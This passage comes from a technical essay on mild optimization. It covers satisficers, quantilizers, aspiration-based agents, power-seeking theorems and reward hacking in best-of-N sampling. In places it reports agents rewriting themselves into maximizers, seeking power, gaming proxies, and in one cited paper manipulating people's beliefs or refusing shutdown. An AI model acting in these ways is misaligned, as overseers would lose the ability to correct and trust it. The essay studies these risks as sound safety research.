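The example also explains why two accounts of satisficers appear to conflict. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable: a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing, but also approves of others. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong denies that it is even consistent, because in some situations a satisficer will prefer to become a maximizer. Sally is in such a situation. Both accounts agree that satisficing is not reflectively stable, which is what a designer of mild agents has to worry about.

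### Caps and ceilings

Several replies to Armstrong change where the cap applies. Armstrong's satisficer has, in effect, the utility min(E[paperclips], 9), where E is the expected value. It accepts a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. A commenter suggested moving the cap inside the expectation, to E[min(paperclips, 9)]. The same gamble then has almost no value, and the agent does better by making nine paperclips. It also gains nothing by rewriting itself on the game show, because 9 and 10 now count the same and the expected value is 8.5 whether or not it does.

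Armstrong answered that an agent with a cap inside the expectation is already a maximizer of a bounded utility. It may not want more than nine paperclips, but it will obsessively count the ones it has to raise its confidence that there are nine. The cap removes the reckless gambles but makes the agent pursue certainty endlessly, as the 0-or-1 maximizer does.

A second suggestion was a two-sided target, such as an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11. An agent with that target would not turn itself into a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (April 2017) takes up this design and describes agents that maximize f(E[U]), where f rises in some places and falls in others. For an ordinary satisficer, f steps up from 0 to 1 at the required level and stays there, so a policy that maximizes expected utility also satisfies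 the agent, provided the level is attainable. With a two-sided target, f comes back down, so the policy that maximizes E[U] usually does not satisfy the agent.

Such agents can make odd, cyclical choices. Suppose three actions yield 0, 5 and 10, the target is an expected value between 4 and 6, and one action will be removed at random before the agent chooses. The agent can plan to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. This plan averages exactly 5, as does the reverse cycle. Every deterministic plan that ranks the actions consistently misses the target, averaging either 3.3 or less, or 6.7 or more. So no utility function over the three actions makes the cyclical plan the only best policy, and the agent is not equivalent to a maximizer of such a function.

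In a second example from *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, an agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever it picks. Picking at random averages 1/2 and always picking the larger averages 2/3, so an agent whose target is a narrow band around 1/2 can choose at random, while one with a narrow band around 2/3 has to maximize. Armstrong also describes an intermediate policy: take the larger number if both exceed 1/2, and otherwise pick at random. (The post gives its average as 19/48, but the correct figure is 25/48, because the larger of two numbers that both exceed 1/2 averages 5/6, not 1/3.) The two-sided target prevents maximization only when the designer sets the band below the maximum achievable average.

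Two-sided targets don't provide full reflective stability either. If the three actions yield 0, 4 and 11 instead, the agent gains by rewriting itself before it learns which action is unavailable. When there is no uncertainty, it can also turn itself into a maximizer of a utility function that is 1 inside the band and 0 outside. Armstrong also points out that no limit on expected value can exclude a random mixture of an extreme policy and a useless one. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion paperclips, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 10, which is between 8 and 11.

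### Satisficers and power

Armstrong worries about what a satisficer might become, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result about satisficers that don't change. Their satisficer picks uniformly at random among the available outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, whose expected utility is at least t. By *power* they roughly mean the ability to reach many different outcomes, and staying alive is the simplest example.

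They illustrate the theorem with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the level is 3, so that two of the three pass. In two of the six possible assignments, death has utility 0 and the satisficer certainly survives. In the other four, death and one fruit both pass, and the satisficer survives half the time. No assignment makes death more likely than survival.

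The general theorem requires a symmetry between the outcomes available without power, A, and those available with it, B. B must contain n copies of A, meaning that swapping the labels of outcomes can turn A into n different parts of B without disturbing the other copies or changing the full set of options. Then, for every utility function, at least n times as many reassignments of its values make the satisficer favour B over A as make it favour A over B. The same result holds for agents that maximize utility, minimize it, or take the best of k random options. A companion theorem extends it to every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, which includes Armstrong's two-sided targets.

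Averaged over the six assignments, the satisficer in the Pac-Man example survives two times in three. So does a maximizer, which survives in four assignments and dies in two, and so does an agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random. The rates match because two of the three outcomes require survival and none of these rules has a built-in bias against those two. The theorem therefore shows that reducing the pressure to maximize does not weaken a tendency that comes from the number of outcomes power makes available. It does not show that satisficers strive for power.

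This tendency depends heavily on the symmetry, not just on having more options. Suppose Pac-Man can no longer choose a fruit, and both routes past the ghost end in a lottery. One gives a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other reverses the odds. If utilities of 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to the cherry, the apple and death, and the level is 8, death is the only option that passes in four of the six possible assignments. There are still two options past the ghost and only one that leads to death, but neither lottery is a copy of certain death, so the symmetry does not hold.

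The theorem also gives every reassignment of utilities equal weight, although designers don't choose goals by shuffling numbers among outcomes. It applies to agents that pick an *outcome* and can bring it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that picks random movements will probably die early in the game. For the same reason, the theorem does not directly apply to a viability threshold in evolutionary search, where candidates come from mutation, which seldom produces a robot that could do anything powerful.

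Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a further objection to this family of theorems. Power can help with many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents can pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank for it, because other things matter too. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on agents pursuing enough power to disempower humanity, and Thorstad holds that the theorems do not establish that they will. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI, but they expect the tendency to seek power to grow with ability. For example, an algorithm too weak to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* will stay there whatever the reward, while one that explores well will leave under most rewards.

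### Aspiration-based agents

The most developed attempt to build a non-maximizing agent is SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Its agents have *aspirations*, which are constraints their results should meet. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the example of buying ten apples or oranges in any combination for at most one euro each. The goal is a set of acceptable values for the number of apples, the number of oranges and the cost, and the agent never combines the three into a single score.

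A reader suggested to Armstrong that a satisficer with several targets might be safer, since maximizing one quantity could ruin another. Armstrong replied that several targets reduce to one, because the agent can satisfice the expected value of its smallest surplus. The reduction is not exact, because separate targets allow some plans that the combined target forbids. For example, an agent might have targets of one apple and one orange, and a coin toss might decide whether it gets two apples or two oranges. It expects one of each, so it meets both separate targets. But however the coin lands, one fruit will be one below its target, so the smallest surplus is always −1 and the plan fails the combined target.

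The algorithm is easiest to follow with one quantity. The agent uses a model of its environment to compute the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each possible action. Suppose it should make 10 paperclips on average. A small machine can produce between 0 and 8, depending on how the agent runs it, and a large one between 12 and 40. The agent moves its target as little as possible to fit each machine, to 8 for the small one and 12 for the large one, then tosses a fair coin to choose between them, which makes the average 10. If the coin selects the large machine, the agent aims for 12, whereas an expected-utility satisficer with a level of 10 could run that machine at full capacity and make 40.

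Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will fall in the acceptable set if the model is correct and the aspiration is feasible. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and no way to return to an earlier one. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, so the method doesn't have to search through all policies. The exception is finding the reference policies used to determine what the agent can reach. This step has no proven limit on its running time, though experiments on random environments suggest that the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of quantities.

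Many policies can meet the same aspiration, so the agent can choose among them for safety. One criterion is how much disorder the agent could cause from its next position if it malfunctioned or tried to. Another is how far its behaviour departs from a default policy, perhaps learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these measures, for the reason Yudkowsky gives against minimizing impact. Their agent chooses actions at random, with safer ones more likely. Under these criteria, the agent's choices no longer depend on expected utility alone, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't apply to it.

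If the acceptable range extends to the highest possible total, the agent starts out as a satisficer. Its later aspirations can shrink below the maximum, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. But the guarantee concerns averages, so by itself it doesn't rule out Armstrong's mixture of an extreme policy with a useless one. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variance low. A designer can also limit probabilities, for example by capping the chance of a particular accident at one in a thousand, but only for accidents the designer has thought of. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens if the agent builds another agent, so reflective stability remains unsolved.

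The experimental evidence is thin. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, which describes a 2023 internship project under Heitzig, adapted two standard learning algorithms to aim for a chosen expected reward and reported promising preliminary results on simple choice problems. In Heitzig's more recent *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the agent instead softly maximizes a measure of how much power people have over their future. The paper analyzes typical situations and a learning experiment in a small grid world, and concludes that such agents might be safer than reward maximizers and still very useful. They would ask for confirmation before causing irreversible change, but they might also manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse a shutdown. The paper leaves open whether such manipulation or refusal is undesirable, since it occurs only when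 it increases human power overall by the paper's measure. That measure is also a proxy, and the agent is again trying to raise a score, though less forcefully than a full maximizer would.

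## Quantilization and its guarantee

A satisficer may take any plan that reaches its target level, including an extreme one. A quantilizer instead chooses a plan at random, with probabilities that stay close to those of a trusted distribution. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing.

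A q-quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, a proxy that scores them, and a fraction q between 0 and 1.

1. It ranks the actions by their expected score on the proxy.
2. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has covered have a combined base probability of q.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits is counted. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it settles on the highest-scoring action that the base distribution can produce. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses in the same way as a pass mark that 10% of candidates reach, with all passers treated equally, so it exerts the same 3.3 bits of pressure. But the designer of a quantilizer sets the pass rate directly, whereas the designer of a pass mark sets a score and has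 to find out how many candidates reach it.

### The cap on probability

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. For every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

because an action inside the top fraction has exactly D(a)/q, an action on the border has at most that, and the rest have zero. Now let c(a) be any hidden cost that the proxy leaves out and that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

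Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

which is 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is or which actions carry it. *Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks an apple at random is very likely safe without having inspected any of them.

MIRI's example of a dangerous maximizer is a program that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose the base distribution consists of strategies that human traders use, and 0.1% of them would cause a crash. If a crash has a cost of 1 and any other outcome has a cost of 0, the bound on expected cost is a bound on the probability of a crash, so a 0.1-quantilizer causes a crash at most 1% of the time. The probability reaches 1% only if every crash-causing strategy is in the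 most profitable tenth. If crashes are unrelated to profit, it stays at 0.1%. The bound rises to 10% at q = 0.01 and to 100% at q = 0.001, because crash-causing strategies could then fill the entire top fraction.

A similar-looking rule, which picks at random among all actions scoring within 10% of the best, has no such ceiling. If only one strategy scores that high, the agent takes it every time, however rare it is among human traders.

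### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among rules that limit cost in this way. Under any rule, an adversary can put the entire hidden cost on the action whose probability the rule raises most. If that probability rises by a factor of t, an expected cost of k under the base distribution becomes tk. A designer who can tolerate a worst-case expected cost of at most tk must therefore keep every action within t times its base probability. Within that limit, the highest expected score comes from giving the top-scoring action t times its base probability, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer with q = 1/t does.

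The same reasoning counts against a tempting alternative, which is to let the agent maximize but penalize it for unlikely actions. Such an agent takes the action with the highest value of

proxy score + λ × log D(a)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. It avoids the most unusual actions, but it still settles on one action and takes it every time. If there are a million equally likely strategies, the penalty is the same for all of them, and the agent takes the top scorer a million times as often as the base distribution would. Its worst-case cost is a million times k, compared with 10k for a 0.1-quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that over a continuous range of actions each single action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

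A designer can instead penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's whole distribution, as Marklund and colleagues do, and the agent then at least randomizes over actions. But Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the resulting probability ratios can grow exponentially with the score, so a few actions can still become far more likely.

### When the proxy also misses gains

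Taylor's guarantee treats whatever the proxy misses as purely harmful. Carey examined what happens when actions can also be better than the proxy indicates. Carey writes the true value of an action as U + I, where U is the proxy score and I is a hidden reward. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and I averages at least −k over them. This bound reflects the idea that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions but must then demonstrate it.

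If I is never positive, as in Taylor's setting, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average U minus k/q. The best q then depends on k. The table gives this lower bound, in standard deviations, when proxy scores are normally distributed with mean zero.

| q | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | −0.01 | −0.10 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.75 | −8.25 |
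| 0.01 | 1.67 | −7.33 | −97.3 |

A strict quantilizer has the best guarantee of the four if the hidden cost is small, and imitation has the best if it is large. The designer rarely knows k. *Embedded Agency* describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

The guarantee is weaker if hidden gains are possible, even when they are bounded. If I can be as high as c, the guaranteed value falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 and k = c = 1, the worst-case hidden loss rises from 10 to 19. This is because hidden gains may have offset hidden losses in the demonstrations, and the quantilizer can lose the gains while keeping the losses.

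If hidden gains are unlimited but hidden losses never exceed c, quantilization is the wrong choice. A maximizer is guaranteed the highest proxy score minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed the average proxy score minus k. Carey proved that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two amounts. Maximizing has the better guarantee if the highest proxy score exceeds the average by more than c − k.

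If gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose two actions each have a base probability of 50%, and a strategy changes these to 51% and 49%. If the first action carries a hidden loss of a million and the second a hidden gain of a million, the demonstrations average zero, but the strategy loses 20,000 on average, and more if the stakes are larger.

That case depends on enormous gains cancelling enormous losses in the demonstrations. An inequality that Huang and colleagues use in their proofs rules this out by limiting the average *squared* error. If the proxy's root-mean-square error is ε under the base distribution, then its average absolute error under a q-quantilizer is at most ε/√q. For a rare disaster, though, Taylor's bound is much tighter. The 0.1% crash has an ε of about 0.032, so at q = 0.1 this inequality only limits the probability of a crash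 to 10%, while Taylor's bound limits it to 1%.

### Ten bits from which list?

One objection is that a quantilizer is little more than a maximizer with a restricted output, on the grounds that a q-quantilizer scores as well on the proxy as a perfect optimizer that has to specify its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. For q = 0.001, that is about ten bits.

An optimizer restricted to about ten bits of output can match a quantilizer that samples from the top 0.1% of its base distribution. A pseudo-random number generator can turn the base distribution into a numbered list of sample strategies. About one in a thousand is in the top 0.1%, so one probably appears within the first few thousand entries, and its number takes ten bits or slightly more to write down. The reverse also holds if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, so that a ten-bit strategy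 has a probability of around one in a thousand. A quantilizer with q slightly smaller than that probability can then only pick strategies at least as good as the best ten-bit one. The objection concludes that quantilizers fail too, because safety researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea.

The second half of the argument depends on the base distribution. A short program that builds a ruthless maximizer may be fairly probable among random programs but is extremely improbable among things human traders do. If its base probability is one in 10³⁰, a 0.001-quantilizer runs it with probability at most one in 10²⁷ per choice. The first half works for any base distribution that a program can sample, but it compares only proxy scores. The optimizer chooses the highest-scoring message it can express, and the hidden cost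 of that message has no upper bound. The objection is therefore strong against a quantilizer over all possible programs but weak against one over ordinary human behaviour.

A quantilizer also rarely delegates to a maximizer if doing so is rare in the base distribution, but it has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too.

Quantilization therefore depends heavily on finding a distribution to trust. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human actions and asking it what a good person would do. The model might instead imitate someone who merely thinks they are good. As q shrinks, the quantilizer can select rarer outputs, and one of them might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. Conversely, a very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost no alternatives.

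More power also requires many more samples, about a thousand for ten bits and a million for twenty. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful. A reader replied that it is fairer to compare a quantilizer with a maximizer, and there Taylor's theorem gives the quantilizer a clear advantage.

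### Repeated decisions

MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The cap of 1/q applies to each choice separately, so after ten choices at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can be 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution.

How much this matters depends on where the hidden cost comes from. Suppose each day's trading has an independent risk of a crash, 0.1% under the base distribution and 1% under the quantilizer. With the quantilizer, the chance of at least one crash over 100 days rises from 9.5% to 63%, but the expected number of crashes is still only ten times the base value. Now suppose a crash requires ten particular trades in a row, each of which makes up exactly the top tenth of that day's options. The quantilizer would make all ten every time, while human traders would do so once in ten billion attempts.

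An agent can avoid this by quantilizing once, over whole ten-day plans. The cap of 10 then covers the entire plan, but the agent optimizes much less. Spreading the same amount of optimization evenly over the ten days would give a q of 0.79 per day, which excludes only the worst fifth of each day's options.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed an intermediate approach for Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward at each step. This approach treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty within the reward function. The penalty for an action in a given state is the same however the agent got there, so only how often the agent takes that action in that state, compared with the base policy, matters. Kosoy showed that the best policy of this kind needs no memory of earlier states, and gave an algorithm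 that finds it in polynomial time. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this model. A disaster that depends on ten trades in a row fits the model only if the state includes a record of the earlier trades.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analysed quantilizing agents in another class of multi-step problems. It left open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns, without a designer to set it.

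### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilization on three games, each with a proxy that a maximizer could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line as quickly as possible. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling. In Video Pinball, the player has to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it would bounce indefinitely.

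To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked whole games of recorded human play by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network trained on all the games and a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

| Game | Human games | Proxy | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
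| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers had higher true scores than the maximizer in all three games, but plain imitation did better than the quantilizers in two of them. Imitation was one of the baselines, so the abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines doesn't hold for those two games.

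The pattern of results also differs from what the theory predicts. Only Video Pinball satisfies the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. Yet quantilization did best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. Forward lean correlated with good performance among the human players, so the games with the most lean were better to imitate. Some of the disappointing results may be due to a shortage of data, since the top tenth of the Video Pinball recordings is only 38 games, and a network that learns from so few may imitate them badly. The theorem also applies only to exact quantilizers, and none of these networks was exact.

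### Best-of-N sampling from language models

A language model can supply the base distribution. In *best-of-N sampling*, a program draws N responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A response is at most N times as likely to appear among N samples as in one, so best-of-N sampling has the same cap on probabilities as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. By the optimality theorem, that quantilizer's expected proxy score is at least as high as that of best-of-N sampling, but its true score can be higher or lower.

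*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible outputs. The best one has a true reward of 0.9 and a base probability of 16%. A faulty scorer ranks two rarer outputs above it, one with a base probability of 3.5% and a true reward of 0.4, the other with 0.5% and 0.1. The remaining two outputs are common and get lower scores, and their true rewards are 0 and 0.5. The table compares the average true reward of best-of-N sampling with that of a quantilizer under the same cap.

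| N, or 1/q | Best-of-N | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

At q = 0.2, the top fraction contains all of the best output, and the quantilizer chooses that output 80% of the time. At q = 0.04, the top fraction contains only the two overrated outputs. Best-of-N sampling peaks at 0.68 when N is 8, then declines more gradually because it sometimes draws neither of the overrated outputs.

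In Wahi's second version, the scorer overrates the most common output, which is worthless and makes up half of the distribution. A 0.5-quantilizer then always picks that output, and the expected hidden cost doubles from 0.45 to 0.9, the most the cap allows. Staying close to the base distribution offers little protection against an error that is already common in it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that true reward keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once as N grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose a response is correct only if its proxy score is in the top 10% but not the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%. Best-of-25 is then right 71% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10%, and best-of-100,000 nearly always, so accuracy changes direction twice.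 For best-of-N sampling, the conclusion does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N sampling can over-optimize when N is large. They measure *regret*, the shortfall in true reward compared with some good policy. A small N may miss the good responses, while a large N finds them but also finds responses that the reward model overrates. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to ε√N, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. The reward model's scores don't reveal this growth. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the chosen response scores at least as well as a fresh sample N/(N+1) of the time, which is 99% for best-of-100, even while regret is growing.

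Whether the danger occurs depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues had the language model Phi-3-Mini generate 8,192 responses to each school mathematics problem and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Accuracy was 5.6% lower than without selection when the reward model had 1.4 billion parameters, and 13.1% higher when it had 7 billion.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found larger declines with a small Llama model and the same 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. As N rose to 512, accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

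Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a remedy that is in effect a quantilizer. It draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M. With 1,000 draws and M = 10, it picks from the best 100. Drawing more responses locates the top tenth more accurately without making the choice stricter, whereas every extra draw in best-of-N sampling does make it stricter. They measure performance by how often the chosen response beats an ordinary one, and prove a guarantee that does not get worse as N grows. They also prove that this rule maximizes the proxy minus a suitable penalty for raising any response's probability more than M-fold, which supports Taylor's optimality result by a different argument. Someone still has to choose M, and they expect ordinary best-of-N sampling to remain more popular where users can tune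 N.

Yu and colleagues penalize unusual responses individually. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract its prediction error from each response's score. Some exploration methods in reinforcement learning instead use this kind of error to reward novelty. With the penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1% on school mathematics and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. The network had trained only on the mathematics problems. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model did better, at 22.1%.

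## Whether thresholded novelty search is mild optimization

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under a trusted distribution. A viability threshold also selects without rewarding the highest scores, so it is tempting to credit thresholded novelty search with the same kind of mildness. The argument for doing so needs four premises. (This form of the argument is a reconstruction, and the derivations and worked numbers below are original unless they come with a source's name.)

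1. The threshold limits pressure on the score, because passing by a wider margin earns nothing.
2. The search does not optimize its choice among the candidates that pass.
3. Candidates come from a base distribution that the designer trusts.
4. All of this stays true as the search repeats.

If all four held, selection could not make any candidate much more likely, and a rare disaster would stay fairly rare. The table shows whether each one holds for four procedures, where p is the pass rate.

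| Procedure | Limited pressure on the score | Unoptimized choice among passers | Trusted base | Holds under repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first acceptable option | Yes, with a cap of 1/p | Yes, if options arrive at random | If the designer has one | For each separate choice |
| Quantilize | Yes, with a cap of 1/q | Yes | If the designer has one | For each separate choice |
| Threshold, unranked reproduction | Yes, while the mark stays fixed | Partly: nothing ranks passers, but some lineages spread | In the first generation at most | No, caps can multiply |
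| Threshold, novelty ranking | Yes, while the mark stays fixed | No | No, selection favours what the base makes rare | No |

### The pass rate as an effective q

Suppose a program draws candidates independently from a base distribution b and keeps the first one that passes. Candidate x may come up on the first draw, or after one failure, or after two, and so on. The chance that the program ends with x is therefore

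b(x) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = b(x)/p

for any x that passes, which is exactly the probability that a quantilizer using the same score, with q set to p, would give it. Simon's searcher is therefore a quantilizer, but only if its options arrive at random from the base.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* defines its simplest quantilizing agent by a reward threshold, δ. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a few states are corrupt, meaning their observed reward may be false. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best δ is about 0.97, and the agent's average true reward is within about 0.06 of the best possible.

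That result assumes that high rewards are common. At least 3% of states must reach a reward of 0.97, so that genuine high-reward states outnumber corrupt ones by about 30 to 1. If only 0.1% of states reached it, all of them could be corrupt, and the result would guarantee nothing.

A pass rate of one in a million gives a cap of a million. A dangerous design that arises once in ten million draws and always passes then makes up a tenth of what the program accepts. With a pass rate of 10%, it would make up one in a million. Both programs treat all passing designs alike and give no credit for extra distance, so both satisfy the first premise equally, but only the program with the 10% pass rate is mild in any useful sense.

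The designer of a pass mark usually doesn't know p in advance, but can limit the number of draws. If the program stops after N draws, it returns x with a probability of at most N × b(x), however strict the mark is. With 1,000 draws and a pass rate of one in a million, it returns nothing 99.9% of the time, and the designer can infer from this that outputs meeting the mark are very rare.

### A base that is harmless because it is feeble

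The cap is a multiple of whatever harm the base distribution already contains. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions would come from. Quantilizer proposals usually suggest human behaviour. In an evolutionary search, the base is the unvetted distribution of offspring that copying and mutation produce from a genome.

The base distribution can still look safe, because most random robots fall over and do little damage. But a pass mark removes these feeble candidates first. Suppose one random design in two million is harmful, one in a million passes, and every harmful design passes. Half of the designs that pass are then harmful, even though harmful designs are very rare in the base distribution. This is consistent with Taylor's bound, which allows expected harm to rise by a factor of a million at this pass rate.

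Human traders make a better base because they are already competent. A designer can take the top tenth of their strategies and get something useful, whereas the top tenth of random robots may still fall over. When competence is rarer in the base, the designer needs a stricter cutoff, which weakens the guarantee.

A long search also produces robots outside its first base distribution. If each offspring carries one mutation, a robot ten mutations away from the seed cannot be among the seed's immediate offspring. Carey gives a theorem that covers this case. If a strategy ever takes an action that the demonstrations never contain, the possible hidden loss has no limit. A designer who trusts only the seed's immediate offspring therefore has no guarantee about their distant descendants.

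### Ten rounds at one half

When the offspring of passers become the next round's candidates, each round starts from a base that selection has already changed. The effect is easiest to calculate along a line of descent, from a first ancestor to a final robot. If half the population passes each round and all passers reproduce equally, each round of selection doubles the probability of every surviving line, so ten rounds multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

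In general, the factor is the product of 1/p over all rounds, where p is the share of the current population that passes. A final design can become more likely by at most this factor, and by less if some of the lineages leading to it would have failed along the way. The factor stops growing once everything passes.

Statisticians use this multiplication deliberately. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a small language model would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) when the probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Random sampling would take far too long. Their program keeps a population of the model's internal states. In each round, it scores how close each state comes to producing the token, discards those below a threshold, copies and varies the survivors, and raises the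 threshold. Multiplying the pass rates from all the rounds gives an estimate of the overall probability.

Thirty rounds of selection that each pass half the candidates reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. With a population of 1,000, this could take a few tens of thousands of evaluations, plus the computation for the variation steps, whereas random draws would take a billion attempts on average for a single success. In a search by independent draws, the number of draws needed to pass a strict threshold limits the search, because a designer will usually give up before reaching one-in-a-billion designs. Reproduction removes this limit, even though each round still looks lenient on its own.

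The product is an upper bound, and the actual effect may be far smaller. If 90% of offspring pass a fixed mark in each generation, the bound after 1,000 generations is a factor of about 10⁴⁵. In the small network described earlier, a hub design has four passing neighbours. If unselected mutation makes all designs equally likely, an endless run leaves the hub only 1.67 times as likely as applying the mark once would.

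How far a population moves depends on how mutation connects the designs. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, finds that "house of cards" mutation, in which a mutant's type does not depend on its parent's, prevents the extra robustness from evolving. Every mutant is then a fresh draw from the base, so every parent's offspring are equally likely to pass, and repeated rounds add nothing to the original 1/p. Most evolutionary searches breed from good designs and rely on offspring resembling their parents.

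Unranked reproduction can also favour lineages that change quickly. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) simulated organisms on a grid whose squares each stood for a way of living. Each organism had a heritable probability of moving to a neighbouring square when it reproduced. In the first version, the population had a fixed size and drifted at random. After 3,000 generations, organisms far from the starting square had higher probabilities of moving than those near it, simply because lineages that move more often travel farther, but the population's average probability had not risen.

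In the second version, every organism had two offspring, each square held a limited number, and the program discarded any surplus without comparing the organisms. The population average now rose too, because a lineage that reached an empty square had room to multiply, and changeable lineages reached empty squares more often. Lehman and Stanley note that the effect would disappear if every square were full from the start. Open-ended searches often limit places too, for instance by restricting how many networks may qualify by solving the same maze, so even unranked passers do not necessarily keep the proportions in which mutation produced them.

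### Novelty ranking against the cap

Novelty ranking departs from the quantilizer's rule much more directly. Among behaviours that pass the threshold, a quantilizer gives rare ones a small probability, whereas novelty ranking gives them a high score because behaviours that mutation seldom produces have few close neighbours.

Suppose 2% of unselected candidates pass, and the passers show 100 distinguishable behaviours, one of which arises once in a billion draws. A program that stops at the first acceptable draw returns that behaviour once in 20 million runs, which is 50 times its base probability and the most the program's cap allows. A novelty search that covers the 100 behaviours evenly returns it once in 100 runs, which is ten million times its base probability and 200,000 times what the cap allows. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer, the first program would return it a thousand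 times less often, but a novelty search that still covered the behaviours evenly would return it just as often.

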